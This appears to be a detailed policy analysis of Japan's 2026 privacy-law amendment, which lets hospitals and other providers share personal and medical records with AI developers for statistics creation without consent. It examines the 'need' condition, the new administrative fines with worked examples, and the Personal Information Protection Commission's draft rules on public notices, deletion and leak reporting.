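Software can remove names from structured data by emptying the name field in every record at once. This doesn't work for unstructured data, where a name can appear anywhere. For example, a doctor might write that Mr Tanaka's wife says he has stopped taking his tablets. Software finds most such names but misses some, so a careful hospital would have someone check the notes. At 30 seconds a note, checking 200,000 notes would take more than 1,600 hours.

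The minister's answer is a good reason not to require hospitals to remove every identifying detail from doctors' notes, but it doesn't justify having no rule for structured fields, which a hospital can clear in minutes. The Alliance had asked for pseudonymisation as the general rule, which leaves room for exceptions, so the Diet could have required hospitals to clear those fields and make reasonable efforts with the rest. The government instead relied on a condition already in the bill.

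### What the recipient "needs"

Article 30-2(5) allows sharing only where the recipient needs to handle the information to create statistics. The government bases its view that carelessly sharing plainly unnecessary names is unlawful on this condition.

The Commission's secretariat set out the limit more precisely in a paper of 1 October 2026. A provider may not share data that carries a high risk to people's rights, is unnecessary for the statistics and is not technically difficult to delete. The ban apparently applies only when all three conditions are met.

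This version would cover more than names, such as a patient's HIV status in a project about broken hips. It may also be stricter on hospitals, since the government had told the Diet about names that are *easy* to delete. Reading 200,000 notes is slow and expensive but not technically difficult. If the Commission intends the paper's wording literally, cost alone would not excuse a hospital, which would undercut much of the minister's argument. The secretariat plans to explain the "need" condition in guidelines, which will have to settle this question.

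The planned rules on deleting unneeded data would limit how long a developer keeps patients' names, but the hospital would already have shared them.

### A hospital that sends pancreatic scans

Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, gave the example of tracking pancreatic cancer through images taken over time. He said that this does not require names and that the government would ask hospitals to delete plainly unnecessary items beforehand. Suppose a hospital sends 20,000 scans of 5,000 patients to a developer training a model to recognize early signs of the disease.

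Scanners usually store the patient's name and date of birth in a header attached to the image, and standard software can blank it. The developer has to know which scans belong to the same person, but a random number for each patient is enough. Sending the headers untouched would therefore fail the "need" condition and be unlawful. For images, that condition protects patients about as well as the Alliance's rule would have.

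It does less for the radiologists' written reports. If the hospital sends those too, some will contain names mid-sentence, and the hospital can argue that it could not reasonably remove them all. A hospital with disorganized records would then be freer to send names than one with tidy records, although its patients are no less exposed.

Suppose half the patients had earlier scans at a second hospital, and the developer wants to join the two sets. It could say that it needs names and birth dates to match them, and INNERVISION (2024), a medical imaging magazine, points out that properly anonymised records cannot be matched with another hospital's. But the two hospitals could use a shared secret key to turn each patient's name and birth date into the same code at both hospitals before sending anything, though they would miss some matches because of spelling differences. The Act doesn't settle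 whether the developer still "needs" the names when a slightly worse method exists, and a developer has an obvious interest in saying that it does.

Even with the name deleted, a rare tumour, a birth date and the dates of two operations may be enough for a colleague or neighbour to recognise a patient. The Commission's wording could call for removing the full birth date where the patient's age would do, but not the tumour, because the model has to learn from it.

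Patients can't easily notice mistakes in this process. The secretariat calls it desirable for the hospital and the developer to confirm and record which data items the project needs. An inspector could then compare that record with the files. But this is not a duty, and if a hospital never recorded why it sent the names, it will be hard to prove that the hospital was careless.

### The "reversal" objection

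After Japan classified medical records as sensitive personal information in 2017, hospitals in principle needed explicit consent to share them, which made research across several hospitals difficult. The Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, in force since May 2018, already lets hospitals share records without that consent. A hospital notifies its patients and, unless they refuse, sends their records to a state-certified operator. The operator links records from different hospitals, removes identifying information and supplies the result to researchers and companies whose applications it has approved.

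Members of the Alliance called the new exemption a "reversal" because a special law for medicine now has stricter entry rules than the general privacy law.

| | Medical data law | Statistics exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | They receive a notice and can refuse | They can look for a public notice, but most adults cannot refuse |
| Who may receive named records | Certified operators | Any business or public body that meets the conditions |
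| Purpose | Medical research and development of broad public benefit | Any statistics creation |
| Check before use | The operator reviews each application | No outside body reviews the project |
| What an AI developer gets | Processed records, typically anonymised | Records that may still contain names |

The government replied that the two laws have different purposes, because the APPI covers all sectors and the exemption lifts the consent requirement only for creating statistics. It rejected certification, which it considered a barrier to data use.

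That explains why the two laws differ, but not why a developer would still choose the stricter one. The developer of the pancreatic model might qualify under both, and the exemption spares it an application and a review. But the exemption lets it produce only general results, while a company that gets anonymised records from a certified operator can study them patient by patient. So "reversal" accurately describes who can get records and what they receive, but is less accurate about what they can do with them.

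The certified operators' experience also weakens two of the government's arguments. One is that removing names would burden hospitals. Under the medical data law, the operator removes the names, so there was already an alternative to giving that work to overworked hospital staff or giving developers named records.

The other is that certification would hold back data use. The Japan Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, runs one of the three certified operators. According to its slides of September 2025, a 12-member committee of doctors, academics, lawyers, a Tokyo resident and others reviews applications. Projects that have received data include a company's work on generative AI and a health-prediction service whose model was trained on anonymised records. About 0.1% of patients had opted out. Some of the rest may not have read their notices, but such a low refusal rate would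 hardly distort a dataset.

The government's argument about scale is stronger. By July 2025, seven years after the law took effect, the three operators had collected records on roughly 5 million people, some perhaps counted twice, in a country of more than 120 million. A developer studying a rare disease or needing a particular type of scan may not find enough cases there. But this supports certifying more operators or speeding up reviews at least as much as it supports doing without them.

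### Professional secrecy

Laws other than the APPI also stop doctors from passing on what patients tell them. The Penal Code makes it a crime for doctors, pharmacists and midwives to reveal patients' secrets without good reason, and separate laws require nurses to keep them confidential, as the Japan Medical Association set out in a 2012 opinion.

An Alliance member asked how the exemption fits with this duty. A parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry answered that a breach of secrecy is not automatically lawful just because the exemption allows the sharing. Whether it is lawful depends on all the circumstances, including whether the disclosure was appropriate. Meeting the exemption's conditions on public notice, security, written agreement and limits on use is one factor in the doctor's favour.

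A hospital can therefore comply with Article 30-2 and still leave its doctors at risk of breaching patient confidentiality. The pancreatic project looks safe if the hospital has removed the names, because its purpose is medical and the intrusion is small. If a supermarket chain wanted psychiatric notes to learn which foods people with depression buy, that could also count as statistics creation. But the doctor would still have to justify disclosing what her patients had told her in confidence, and the chain's profits would be a weak justification.

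On this reading, secrecy law partly makes up for the exemption's lack of a public-interest test, but not reliably. The ministry gave no examples of what would be appropriate, so cautious hospitals may refuse good projects while bolder ones take the risk. Prosecutors also can't charge anyone with the Penal Code offence unless the victim complains, and patients who never see the notice won't complain.

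### Medical and patient bodies

Doctors' organisations objected early, though mostly not to the use of data itself. In its opinion of 14 March 2025, more than a year before the bill, the Japan Medical Association called it "extremely dangerous" to let businesses receive sensitive data on the basis of a public notice, since some of them do not properly understand privacy or security. FACTA used the phrase in a subheading in July 2026, but the association was responding to the Commission's first proposal, which did not yet include the low-risk condition.

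The association compared the proposal with ordinary treatment. Under the national system for sharing records, even a doctor treating a patient can open that patient's past records only after an identity check and with the patient's consent, whereas a software company would need neither. The government would presumably answer that a treating doctor acts on what she reads about the person, while a developer does not. But patients usually benefit when a doctor uses their records and may gain nothing when a developer does, so it is odd that only the doctor needs their consent.

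By September 2025 the association said it could accept a system with an opt-out or public notice, pseudonymised data and strict review. It did not list individual consent as a condition. It warned that the exemption would put a "big brake" on the reuse of medical data by damaging trust, as errors in linking insurance records had damaged trust in the digital health insurance card. The association runs a certified operator, so it has an interest in keeping that route attractive. But its argument about trust doesn't depend on that interest, and others without a stake made the same argument.

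日本医学会連合, the federation of medical societies, and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics made two requests in their joint opinion of 18 June 2026. They first asked that hospitals share only the minimum data a project requires, which they said would lead naturally to pseudonymisation. This request is stricter than the "need" condition as the government explained it, because it makes no general exception for names that are troublesome to remove.

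The second was a statutory duty on recipients to keep the data secure, which the societies said the bill left to guidelines. They were partly mistaken, since Article 30-2(14) does impose such a duty. But they were right that only the hospital assesses a recipient's security before the transfer, and it has to answer for its choice. A small hospital is unlikely to employ anyone who can audit an AI company. The societies suggested certifying recipients or requiring privacy-enhancing technologies. An unnamed respondent in the Commission's 2025 summary had also asked for outside certification, arguing that without it, people who never intended to follow the rules could become recipients.

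The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions, an association of hospitals and clinics known as Min-iren, was more critical. In a statement of 13 July 2026, three days after the Act passed, it called for an early revision and criticised the lack of any duty to anonymise. It argued that patients who stop trusting hospitals with their information may put off treatment or refuse to take part in research. It also pointed out that genetic data affects relatives. Removing the patient's name from a genome does little to protect those relatives, and the old consent rule would also do little, because it required only the patient's consent.

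Patient groups took some part in the discussion before the bill. 内閣府's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026), the minutes of a regulatory reform meeting on 11 March, lists as attendees Shinsuke Amano, who heads the national federation of cancer patient groups, and representatives of the patient organisation PPeCC. The meeting discussed what medical data an organisation should be able to use without consent. Patients with serious illnesses stand to gain most from better diagnosis, but they also have the most revealing records. The public objections to named records, however, have come mainly from doctors, lawyers and consumer groups.

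### Waiting for the medical guidelines

After the Diet rejected the amendment to exclude sensitive data, the upper-house committee asked the government to revise its guidance for the medical sector. The committee wanted the government to address secrecy, explain how the exemption fits with the ethical guidelines for medical research on human subjects, and respect any special rules in other laws (三宅法律事務所 reprints the full text).

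No revision appears to have followed so far. In its October paper, the Commission's secretariat quoted the request but left guidelines to later meetings. Watanabe expects the rules and guidelines to call for sensitive details to be deleted, pseudonymised or protected by technical means before anyone shares them. If he is right, the rules for hospitals will be close to what the Alliance wanted. His forecast goes further than the October test, which still allows names to be shared when they are technically difficult to remove.

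The government has a separate plan to link medical databases, which the Japan Federation of Bar Associations addressed in its July opinion. The plan might give developers a third route to medical records, but the exemption would still be the only route that lets them receive named records directly.

Hospitals may have little time to prepare. The Commission and the health ministry announced matching changes to the existing guidance for medical and care providers, which dates from April 2017, on 1 March 2022, one month before earlier APPI amendments took effect. If they again give one month's notice and the cabinet uses the full two years, hospitals will not learn until June 2028 which names they have to remove.

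## Can fines deter misuse once consent is gone?

The new fines should discourage companies from selling data they obtained under the statistics exemption. They will do little about poor security or about misuse that earns no money, because a fine takes away only what a company received for a violation.

Supporters of the 2026 Act argue that stronger enforcement after misuse can make up for looser consent rules. Enforcement under the old law was too weak to do this. PwC Legal Japan explains that a company that broke the APPI generally risked criminal penalties only if it continued after the Commission had ordered it to stop. A broker that sold a list and stopped when ordered could therefore keep the money.

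### How the fine works

Articles 148-3 to 148-17 apply to four groups of violations:

- giving personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at that person's request;
- acquiring personal information by deception or other improper means, contrary to Article 20(1), and then using it;
- sharing personal data without the consent that Article 27(1) requires;
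- using data obtained under the statistics exemption for another purpose, or passing it on.

Four more conditions apply. The company must have received money or something else of value for the violation or for stopping it, as when a website publishes people's debts and charges them to remove the entries. The violation must affect more than 1,000 people, the harm must be more than minor, and the company must have failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.

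PwC Legal Japan describes the last condition as a requirement that the harm be significant. The Commission's January 2026 policy paper phrased it as an exception for cases where the harm is not great. In a borderline case, this difference could decide whether the Commission has to show that the harm was large or the company has to show that it was small.

Reasonable care is the vaguest condition. The government said it would depend on the size of the business and on what data it handles and how, and promised guidelines. Members of the upper house asked about a developer that promises to use shared data for AI within the exemption, then builds profiles of individuals. They wanted to know whether the organisation that supplied the data would also have to pay a fine. The government answered that it probably would not if it had taken reasonable care, but that simply believing the developer would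 not be enough. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 advises suppliers to get the developer's plans in writing, reserve a right to audit, and check afterwards that the developer is doing what the public notice describes.

Even a careless supplier pays no fine if it gave the data away, because it received no payment that the Commission could claim. If a hospital shared its records in return for free use of the finished chatbot, that use might count as payment, and someone would have to estimate its value.

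The basic fine equals what the company received. This is harsher than taking only its profit, because a broker that spent 1 million yen acquiring a list would lose that money too. A cabinet order will set the exact method of calculation. Repeat offenders pay more only if they have already received an order to pay a fine. A company that reports its own violation pays less. The law firm's commentary confirms both adjustments but doesn't give the rates.

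### Three invented cases

Assume that the broker took no precautions and that the harm was serious.

| Case | Money received | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| A broker sells 50,000 people's records without consent, at 100 yen each | 5 million yen | 5 million yen |
| The broker sells only 900 people's records, at the same price | 90,000 yen | None |
| Hackers steal 2 million records from a retailer that had put off a 30-million-yen security upgrade | None | None |

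The second broker pays no fine because 900 is below the threshold, whatever the records contain or cost. If they were psychiatric records sold for 10,000 yen each, the broker would make 9 million yen, more than in the first case, and still pay no fine. The broker could also avoid fines on larger sales by splitting them into batches of 900, unless the Commission can add the batches together.

The retailer avoids a fine because failing to keep data secure is not on the list of violations, and because it received no payment for its customers' records. To fine it, the Diet would have to add security failures to the list and base the amount on something other than payments received, such as the 30 million yen that the retailer saved.

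### Would the broker still come out ahead?

A fine equal to the proceeds only returns a violator to where it started, and only if the Commission catches it. A company that could deduct the fine from its taxable income would lose even less. For the 2027 tax reform, the Commission's secretariat has asked that these fines not be deductible, as is already the rule for similar fines under other laws.

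Suppose the first broker pays tax at 30% and has no other costs. If nobody catches it, it keeps 3.5 million yen of the 5 million. If the Commission fines it, it ends up with nothing if the fine is deductible. If the fine is not deductible, it still owes 1.5 million yen in tax on the sale, so it loses that amount. Even then, selling the records is profitable on average unless the Commission catches more than 70% of such sales. If a repeat offender had to pay a 50% surcharge on top of the fine, that threshold would fall to about 47%.

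These calculations leave out reputation and the risk of prison. A listed retailer has plenty to lose from a scandal and would probably obey the law even if violations were much less likely to be detected. List brokers that supply fraudsters have less to lose, and they are among the businesses the fine was designed for.

### What the list leaves out

Opposition members in both houses called the fines too low and too narrow. The Communists pressed hardest for fines on security failures, since these cause most serious leaks, according to 三宅法律事務所's summary of the debate. The government said it left security failures out because they range from deliberate neglect to honest mistakes, so fining all of them would be disproportionate, and because a fine based on the costs a company had saved would be hard to calculate.

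The second reason has some merit, because nobody can say exactly what a proper security system would have cost. The first is weaker, because the Act already exempts companies that took reasonable care and cases where the harm was minor, and the same conditions could have excluded honest mistakes.

Critics also pointed out a gap that affects AI more directly: the list of violations that can lead to fines omits the unlawful acquisition of sensitive information. A developer that crawls the web for such information without publishing the required notice breaks Article 20(2), but avoids a fine unless the Commission can show that it used deception or other improper means. A developer that publishes the notice and then sells the data can be fined, so the less honest developer can fare better.

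A contractor that trains its own model on a client's customer records breaks Article 30-3, which is also not on the list of violations that can lead to a fine, although the Commission might be able to treat some cases as unlawful sharing. If the same company had received the records under the exemption, misusing them for money could have led to a fine.

The fines don't cover people who look at records out of curiosity, which many patients would fear more than a broker's misuse. The government told the Diet that even a quick look at someone's record for an unrelated reason breaks the law, as 渡邉 notes. But no fine applies to an engineer who looks up a neighbour's medical history, because this affects only one person and earns the engineer nothing.

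The government also limited developers' liability for models that reveal personal data. A developer that took reasonable technical measures would not automatically break the exemption's rules or face a fine if its results could still be traced to individuals. That is fair to careful developers, since no general technique can prove that a model has completely forgotten someone's data. The government accepted this too, but concluded that it would investigate afterwards rather than require audits or advance approval. If a careful developer's chatbot repeats a patient's diagnosis, the patient is harmed, but there may be nobody to fine.

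The government generally answered critics that a first scheme has to start small and that it would review the amounts and conditions every three years. If the main provisions take effect in July 2028, the first review would come around 2031, and any stronger fine would need another law. The government said it would look at how many notices companies had published and how often the Commission had issued guidance, recommendations and orders. Those numbers will need careful reading, because a year without fines could mean that companies behaved well or that the Commission missed misconduct.

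### Europe and South Korea

Under Article 83 of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are half that for security failures. In 2020 the British regulator, which was still applying the GDPR, fined British Airways 20 million pounds over a breach that affected more than 400,000 customers but would not have led to a fine under Japan's new system.

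Suppose a retailer with an annual turnover of 500 billion yen unlawfully sells 50,000 customer records for 5 million yen. The basic fine would be 5 million yen in Japan, while the maximum in the EU would be 20 billion yen, 4,000 times as much. European fines must be proportionate and are usually far below the maximum, so the real gap would be smaller. But a European regulator can fine a company without finding out what it earned from the violation, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

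South Korea has gone further than the EU. On 11 September 2026 it raised its maximum fine from 3% to 10% of total turnover for the most serious cases, according to the South Korean law firm Hwawoo. These include deliberate or grossly negligent violations repeated within three years, and harm to 10 million people or more.

### Orders and criminal penalties

For violations that bring in no money, the Commission's orders matter more than its fines. The amended Article 148 lets the Commission act before serious harm is imminent. It can also order a company to inform the people affected, publish the facts or take other steps to protect them. According to 三宅法律事務所, an order could specify whom the company must tell, what it must tell them and by when. This helps patients whose records a developer has misused, because they may have no other way to find out.

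Under Article 148-2, the Commission can ask, but not require, hosting companies, cloud providers and other businesses to stop helping a violator. A hosting company that wants to keep its reputation will probably comply, but one that specialises in illegal sites probably won't.

The Act also makes it a crime to misuse or hand over a database of personal information in order to harm someone. The old offence covered only acts done for illicit gain, so an employee who leaked customer files out of revenge could fall outside it. The law firm's July commentary on the promulgated Act puts the new maximum penalty at two years in prison or a fine of 1 million yen, double the old maximum. Its April commentary on the bill put it at three years or 5 million yen. The Diet did not amend the bill, so at least one commentary is wrong, and the maximum needs to be checked against the statute.

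The wider orders and the administrative fines apply only to violations committed once the new provisions take effect. A company that continues an old scheme after that can be fined for the part that continues.

### Companies outside Japan

The Commission can fine a foreign company that the APPI covers. The government told the Diet that Japanese consuls would deliver the payment order and that the authorities could seize property the company has in Japan. It admitted that enforcement would be difficult if the company had no property there.

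A large American company with a Tokyo office and Japanese customers will probably pay a fine, since it has money in Japan and wants to keep doing business there. A small company abroad that obtains pooled patient records and resells them can ignore the order to pay, and the Commission would need help from the authorities in that company's country to enforce it.

The Commission could still fine the Japanese organisation that supplied the records if it had been careless, but only up to the amount the supplier received. If a pharmacy chain sold its records for 2 million yen and the foreign buyer resold them for 50 million, the chain could lose its 2 million while the buyer kept the 50 million. The strongest protection is therefore the supplier's own check before it sends anything abroad, but a supplier that charges nothing faces no fine for failing to check properly.

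### Group lawsuits and individual remedies

The Commission shelved a proposal to let consumer organisations sue, partly because privacy violations can harm people who are not consumers, such as job applicants whose details a recruiter misuses.

That justifies designing the system carefully, but it is a weak reason to have no system. The government was willing to start small with fines, and it could have done the same here. A first version could have covered people like the customers of the three retailers in the earlier example, who are plainly consumers.

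The Commission's policy paper instead proposes better communication, with consumer organisations collecting people's concerns about how companies use their data and the Commission improving its telephone advice line. Complaints may well help the Commission notice a pattern, but they do not compensate anyone.

The difference in deterrence could be large. Suppose a court would award 5,000 yen for distress to each of the 50,000 people whose records the broker sold. The broker would owe them 250 million yen in total, 50 times the fine. Even if only a tenth joined a group claim, it would owe 25 million yen. Hardly anyone would sue alone for 5,000 yen, and the fine goes to the state.

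When members asked what people could do about unlawful sharing under another of the new consent exceptions, the government said they could demand that the company stop, ask the Commission for advice and mediation, and finally go to court. The same steps should be open to someone whose data a company shares in breach of the statistics exemption. But they first have to discover the breach, and if the data has already reached a third company, stopping the original sender will not retrieve it.

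### Can the Commission catch violators?

Both Diet committees wanted the Commission to have more staff and money, and EU reviewers had noted its relatively low level of enforcement in 2023. In its tax request, the secretariat said it could not estimate how many fines it would issue, because the number depends on individual cases.

To impose a fine, the Commission has to establish what happened inside a company's systems, count the people affected, assess the harm, trace the money and deal with the company's claim that it took reasonable care. This may be fairly simple for a broker with a price list and a bank account. It is much harder if an AI developer quietly uses hospital records to improve a product that it sells to hundreds of customers, because the Commission must work out which part of the developer's income came from the violation, and whether any of it counts as payment for the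 misuse.

The reduced fine for companies that report themselves could make up for some of this, since they know things that an inspector would struggle to find. But a company that reports itself is still likely to pay something, and it would pay nothing if it kept quiet and the Commission never found out.

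## Can the Commission's rules supply the missing safeguards?

The Commission's rules could make data sharing under the exemption much easier to discover, and could require developers to protect the records they receive and delete them afterwards. The rules probably won't let patients refuse to have their records shared, because the Act gives most adults no such right and the secretariat's October outline does not add one. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have adopted any rules for the exemption or published a complete draft for public comment.

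### What the Act leaves open

Three levels of detail sit below the Act: cabinet orders, the Commission's binding rules, and the Commission's guidelines explaining how it reads the law. A cabinet order will set out the method for calculating fines, according to MLex's *Japan's PPC outlines plans for implementing amended privacy law* (2026). The secretariat's paper of 1 October lists no cabinet order for the exemption, so the Commission will settle nearly everything about it that the Act doesn't.

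| Matter | Where the detail will go |
|---|---|
| Which statistics and AI development carry little enough risk to qualify | Commission rules |
| What developers must do to delete unneeded data and prevent re-identification | Commission rules, as part of the low-risk test |
| What the public notices contain and how organisations publish them | Commission rules |
| What arrangements a recipient abroad must have | Commission rules |
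| When a recipient "needs" the data | Guidelines |
| What the agreement between provider and recipient contains | The Act sets the basic requirement, and the secretariat suggests good practice |

The last row leaves a gap. Besides the data items that a project needs, the secretariat calls it "desirable" for the two parties to confirm and record what the project will produce and how the recipient will protect the data. Under the Commission's existing general guidelines, a company does not break the law merely by ignoring something "desirable". A hospital and a developer could therefore sign a one-page agreement that only refers to the exemption.

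### The drafting so far

The Commission began with a work plan, which the e-Gov Data Portal dates to three weeks after the Diet passed the Act. Hirokazu Yoshida, a security specialist at the IT company CloudNative, says the plan included a roadmap to implementation.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Work plan |
| 26 August | Overview of the matters left to orders, rules and guidelines |
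| 9 September | The Commission announces wider consultation with groups representing individuals and businesses |
| 1 October | The secretariat presents a 53-page draft on the exemption, contractors and data breaches |
| 7 October | The Commission issues an alert after several large leaks |
| Late October | Planned start of formal hearings |
| 28 October | The Commission settles draft changes to its security guidelines and announces a study group on public-sector data |
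| 29 October to 27 November | Public comment on the security guidelines |

The October draft is the second in a series. Rijo reports that the secretariat put each proposal to the Commission as a question, and in several places invited suggestions for items it had not listed. The draft gives no date for the rules to take effect. The Commission will discuss improper use, enforcement and the guidelines at later meetings.

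The study group is a separate project, and the statistics exemption for companies does not depend on its work. According to the news site 日本時事新聞, the group will review how ministries and municipalities handle personal information, which departments now tend not to share with each other, and will publish an interim report in autumn 2027.

### Four systems for developers

In the secretariat's outline, developing an AI model counts as statistics creation if the finished model has no remaining link to specific people and the developer has adequate systems to:

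1. prevent anyone from using the data for another purpose;
2. prevent unlawful transfers to third parties;
3. keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the source data;
4. delete data that the project no longer needs.

The outline makes these systems part of the definition of statistics creation. Suppose a clinic chain sends patient records to a developer that has no procedure for deleting them. Even if the developer uses them to train a harmless model that forecasts demand for flu vaccine, its work would apparently not count as statistics creation, so the clinics would have needed their patients' consent. If the developer had paid for the records, the clinics could be fined for sharing them unlawfully. The clinics therefore have a strong reason to check the developer's systems first.

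This would partly make up for the lack of fines for poor security, since a developer with no real security system might not qualify for the exemption. The effect would be limited, because a developer with a sound system that hackers defeated anyway would presumably still qualify.

The deletion requirement would also be stricter than the present law, which only requires companies to try to delete personal data they no longer need. But AI developers can nearly always find a reason to keep training data. A developer that finishes a model in 2029 may want the same records in 2031 to train a better one or to investigate a complaint about the first. If the rules let the developer decide when it no longer needs the records, it could keep them for years without breaking the rules. Compliance would be much easier to check if the agreement set a deadline and required reasons for any extension.

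All four systems concern how the developer handles records, so none would stop the insurer in the earlier example from using the results to raise premiums. The outline of the definition also does not exclude analysis intended for discrimination, though the Commission could still add such an exclusion.

### A web page for each arrangement

The Act already requires the provider and the recipient to publish their names and a description of the project. The secretariat proposes that this information be highly transparent and easy to search. As Rijo describes the draft, each data-sharing arrangement would have one web page that names both parties and that search engines can read. A notice behind a login or blocked from search engines would not be enough.

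The separate pages matter as much as the search engines. Suppose a hospital group shares data with five developers for four purposes. If it listed them all in its privacy policy, a reader could not tell which developer was using the data for which purpose. With a page for each arrangement, she could see that one company was studying broken hips and another was working on psychiatric notes.

Projects that pool data are harder to fit into this scheme. The example of the three retail chains has three providers and one developer. If each chain published a page naming only itself and the developer, a pharmacy customer might not learn that the developer was also receiving records of her supermarket purchases. The rules could prevent this by requiring every page to name all the providers in a joint project.

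Developers that crawl the web for public sensitive information would publish a notice too, but there would be no provider to list in it. Someone who blogs about her illness could read that a company collects public web pages to train a language model without learning whether it had collected her blog. She could take the blog down, but that would not remove any copy the company already had. How much detail the rules require about sources matters more to her than whether the page is searchable.

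### What a patient could learn

Suppose a hospital in Osaka treated a woman for depression. She searches online for the hospital's name and the Japanese term for "statistics creation", and finds a page about a company developing software to summarise doctors' notes. She now knows who has the records and roughly why.

She could not tell from the basic items whether her own record was included, or whether it still had her name on it. The Act lets the Commission add items, and the two most useful to her would be the departments and years the records come from and whether they include names. If the page listed the orthopaedic department as the source, she could stop worrying, but if it listed psychiatry from 2015 to 2025, she would have a specific question to ask.

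She also might not find out about everyone who handles the data. The secretariat's diagram shows that the recipient may not pass the data to third parties but can use contractors if it supervises them. A cloud company or a firm that labels the notes could therefore have copies without appearing on the page, unless the rules require the recipient to list its contractors.

Most patients will never search these pages, because a person who deals with 30 organisations would have to look up each one every few months. Searchable pages are likely to be more useful to consumer groups and journalists, who could collect them with software and compare them. They might notice that one little-known company is receiving records from 60 hospitals, which no single patient would see.

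The Commission could cheaply meet much of the Diet committees' request that it keep track of the notices by publishing an index of them on its website. The index would also reveal mismatches in which organisations the notices name, such as a developer listing a hospital that has published none.

### What she could do next

The patient could start by complaining to the hospital. The APPI requires businesses to try to deal with complaints properly and promptly, and the secretariat lists this duty for both the provider and the recipient. If the hospital had not yet sent the records, it could choose to leave hers out. But the Act's conditions do not appear to include a waiting period between the notice and the transfer, so the hospital could publish the notice in the morning and send the records that afternoon. A 30-day wait would be a very small burden for most projects and would make complaints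 much more useful.

She could also make a formal request under Article 35. The secretariat's diagram includes requests for the provider to stop sharing the data and for the recipient to stop using or erase it. These rights generally apply only where a business has broken certain rules, no longer needs the data, has had a serious leak, or is likely to harm the person's rights or legitimate interests. The last ground looks the most promising for a patient who can't prove a violation, but the hospital would answer that the exemption covers only low-risk activities. And if the developer received the records without names, it might not be able to find hers.

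If she suspected a violation, she could take the page to the Commission, which could compare the promised purpose with the developer's products. The page could also help with a complaint that a doctor had breached confidentiality, since she would at least know that the hospital was sharing records.

It is less certain whether the Commission would act. In a May 2026 interview with the website Business Lawyers, the legal scholar Katsuya Uga said the Commission had issued only one emergency order in the system's first 20 years. He blamed the strict legal conditions and praised the bill for relaxing them, but thought the Commission should not normally have to issue a recommendation before an order. Waiting for both steps would be hard for a patient whose data is spreading.

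### Leaks and contractors

The secretariat's paper also covers a plan to make companies report unlawful transfers of personal data to the Commission, as they already report serious leaks. If a developer passed hospital records to another company without permission, failing to report it would be a further violation. The plan would give honest companies a clear duty to report when an employee sends a file to the wrong business partner, though it would not catch a determined wrongdoer.

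Other parts of the plan would reduce reporting. If an outside body had checked a company's procedures, the company could skip some preliminary reports and batch its reports of cases where it sent one person's data to the wrong recipient. According to Rijo, 84% of reports involve leaks affecting a single person. Batching these reports would free staff for serious cases, but a leak of one person's psychiatric record can do more harm than a leak of a thousand people's email addresses.

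The consumer groups feared that companies would also stop telling the people affected. The secretariat's paper gives a fairly narrow example, a leak of internal customer numbers that mean nothing to whoever obtains them. If the final rules stay close to that example, companies would still normally have to notify patients whose records leak.

The rules will specify what an outsourcing contract must contain to exempt a contractor from most of the APPI's duties. The exemption is for contractors that only follow the client's instructions, and the standard example is a data-entry firm that types in forms. One likely term is a promise to tell the client promptly about a leak.

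The draft security guidelines are more specific about preventing leaks. According to 日本時事新聞, the Commission would add a general ban on reusing passwords, tighter limits on accounts with special privileges, and multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. It would also add "zero trust", which means checking every access request, even those from inside the company's network. Companies reported 830 leaks from unauthorised access in the first half of October.

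These changes apply to companies generally and would help protect the records that developers hold before training. But the Commission is adding them to its examples of security methods, so a company would not automatically break the law by choosing another method.

### How the drafts compare with the demands

The table compares the October outline, and the security draft where relevant, with the main requests. "Met" means the draft would meet the request if the Commission adopted it unchanged.

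| Request | Made by | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that people can easily find | Both Diet committees | Largely met, for those who search |
| Active monitoring of notices | Upper-house committee | Open. Searchable pages would make it easier. |
| Protection against leaks before data becomes statistics | Bar federation | Partly met, through security and deletion |
| Measures against identifying people by matching data | Both committees | Partly met. The outline covers restoring source data but sets no test. |
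| Attention to what AI models can infer | Upper-house committee | Unmet in the outline |
| Sharing only the minimum medical data | Medical societies | Partly met. Some unnecessary data can stay if it is technically difficult to delete. |
| Certification of recipients, or required privacy-enhancing technologies | Medical societies | Unmet |
| A right to stop the use without proving a violation | Bar federation | Unmet beyond the existing limited grounds |
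| Limits on the finished statistics | Bar federation | Mostly unmet. The results must not be linked to individuals. |
| Clear criteria for not telling people about a leak | Both committees | Partly met, by an example |
| Revised medical guidelines | Upper-house committee | Not yet drafted |
| A clear statement of which AI development qualifies | Keidanren | Partly met. Examples are to come in guidelines. |
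| Notices that describe recipients only in general terms | Keidanren | Refused by the Act |

The draft does most to require public disclosure and least to give people a choice, partly because the Commission cannot add new rights to the Act by making rules. But the Commission may still be able to require some choice. Its secretariat already treats the low-risk test as a way to require deletion and security. By the same reasoning, the Commission could decide that sharing medical records is low-risk only if the hospital first lets patients object.

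The Commission's rules could conceivably give patients a right to object, but this is unlikely. A developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act, and would cite the government's statement to the Diet that a notice gives people no right to be left out. The lower-house committee's request not to interpret statistics creation narrowly would also count against the rule. A waiting period or a fuller notice would be easier to defend, because the Act expressly lets the Commission decide how notices work.

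The draft also falls short of what the government told the Diet. According to 三宅法律事務所, the government repeatedly said it would use rules and guidelines to steer companies towards deleting, pseudonymising or otherwise protecting sensitive data before sharing it or training on it. The four systems in the October outline do not include pseudonymisation. The guidelines could still cover pseudonymisation, but with less force than a binding rule.

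### Responses to the drafts

The Commission planned to hear from Consumer Rights Japan, the Japan Youth Council and MyDataJapan, a group that promotes people's control over their own data, according to MLex's *Japan's DPA to broaden consultations on amended privacy-law rules* (2026). It also planned to consult business groups. None of these organisations appears to have published a detailed response to the October draft, so their reactions still mostly have to be inferred from what they said earlier.

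Businesses have the clearest reason to object to the web pages. Keidanren wanted companies to be able to keep their partners secret, which is harder when anyone can find the pages through a search engine. The Act requires both parties to be named, so companies can now realistically argue only about the details. They might ask the Commission to accept a short description of a model or to let several related transfers share a page. Consumer groups have an interest in fuller descriptions and a separate page for each transfer.

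Advisers to companies have responded more practically. In August, Yoshida recommended that IT departments list the contracts and internal rules they would need to change, but wait for the Commission's rules before settling the wording. Contracts drafted now might omit something the rules require. The law firm 三宅法律事務所 went further for sensitive data, advising companies to design projects assuming they will not handle it in raw form. A hospital that follows this advice would take more precautions than the October outline requires.

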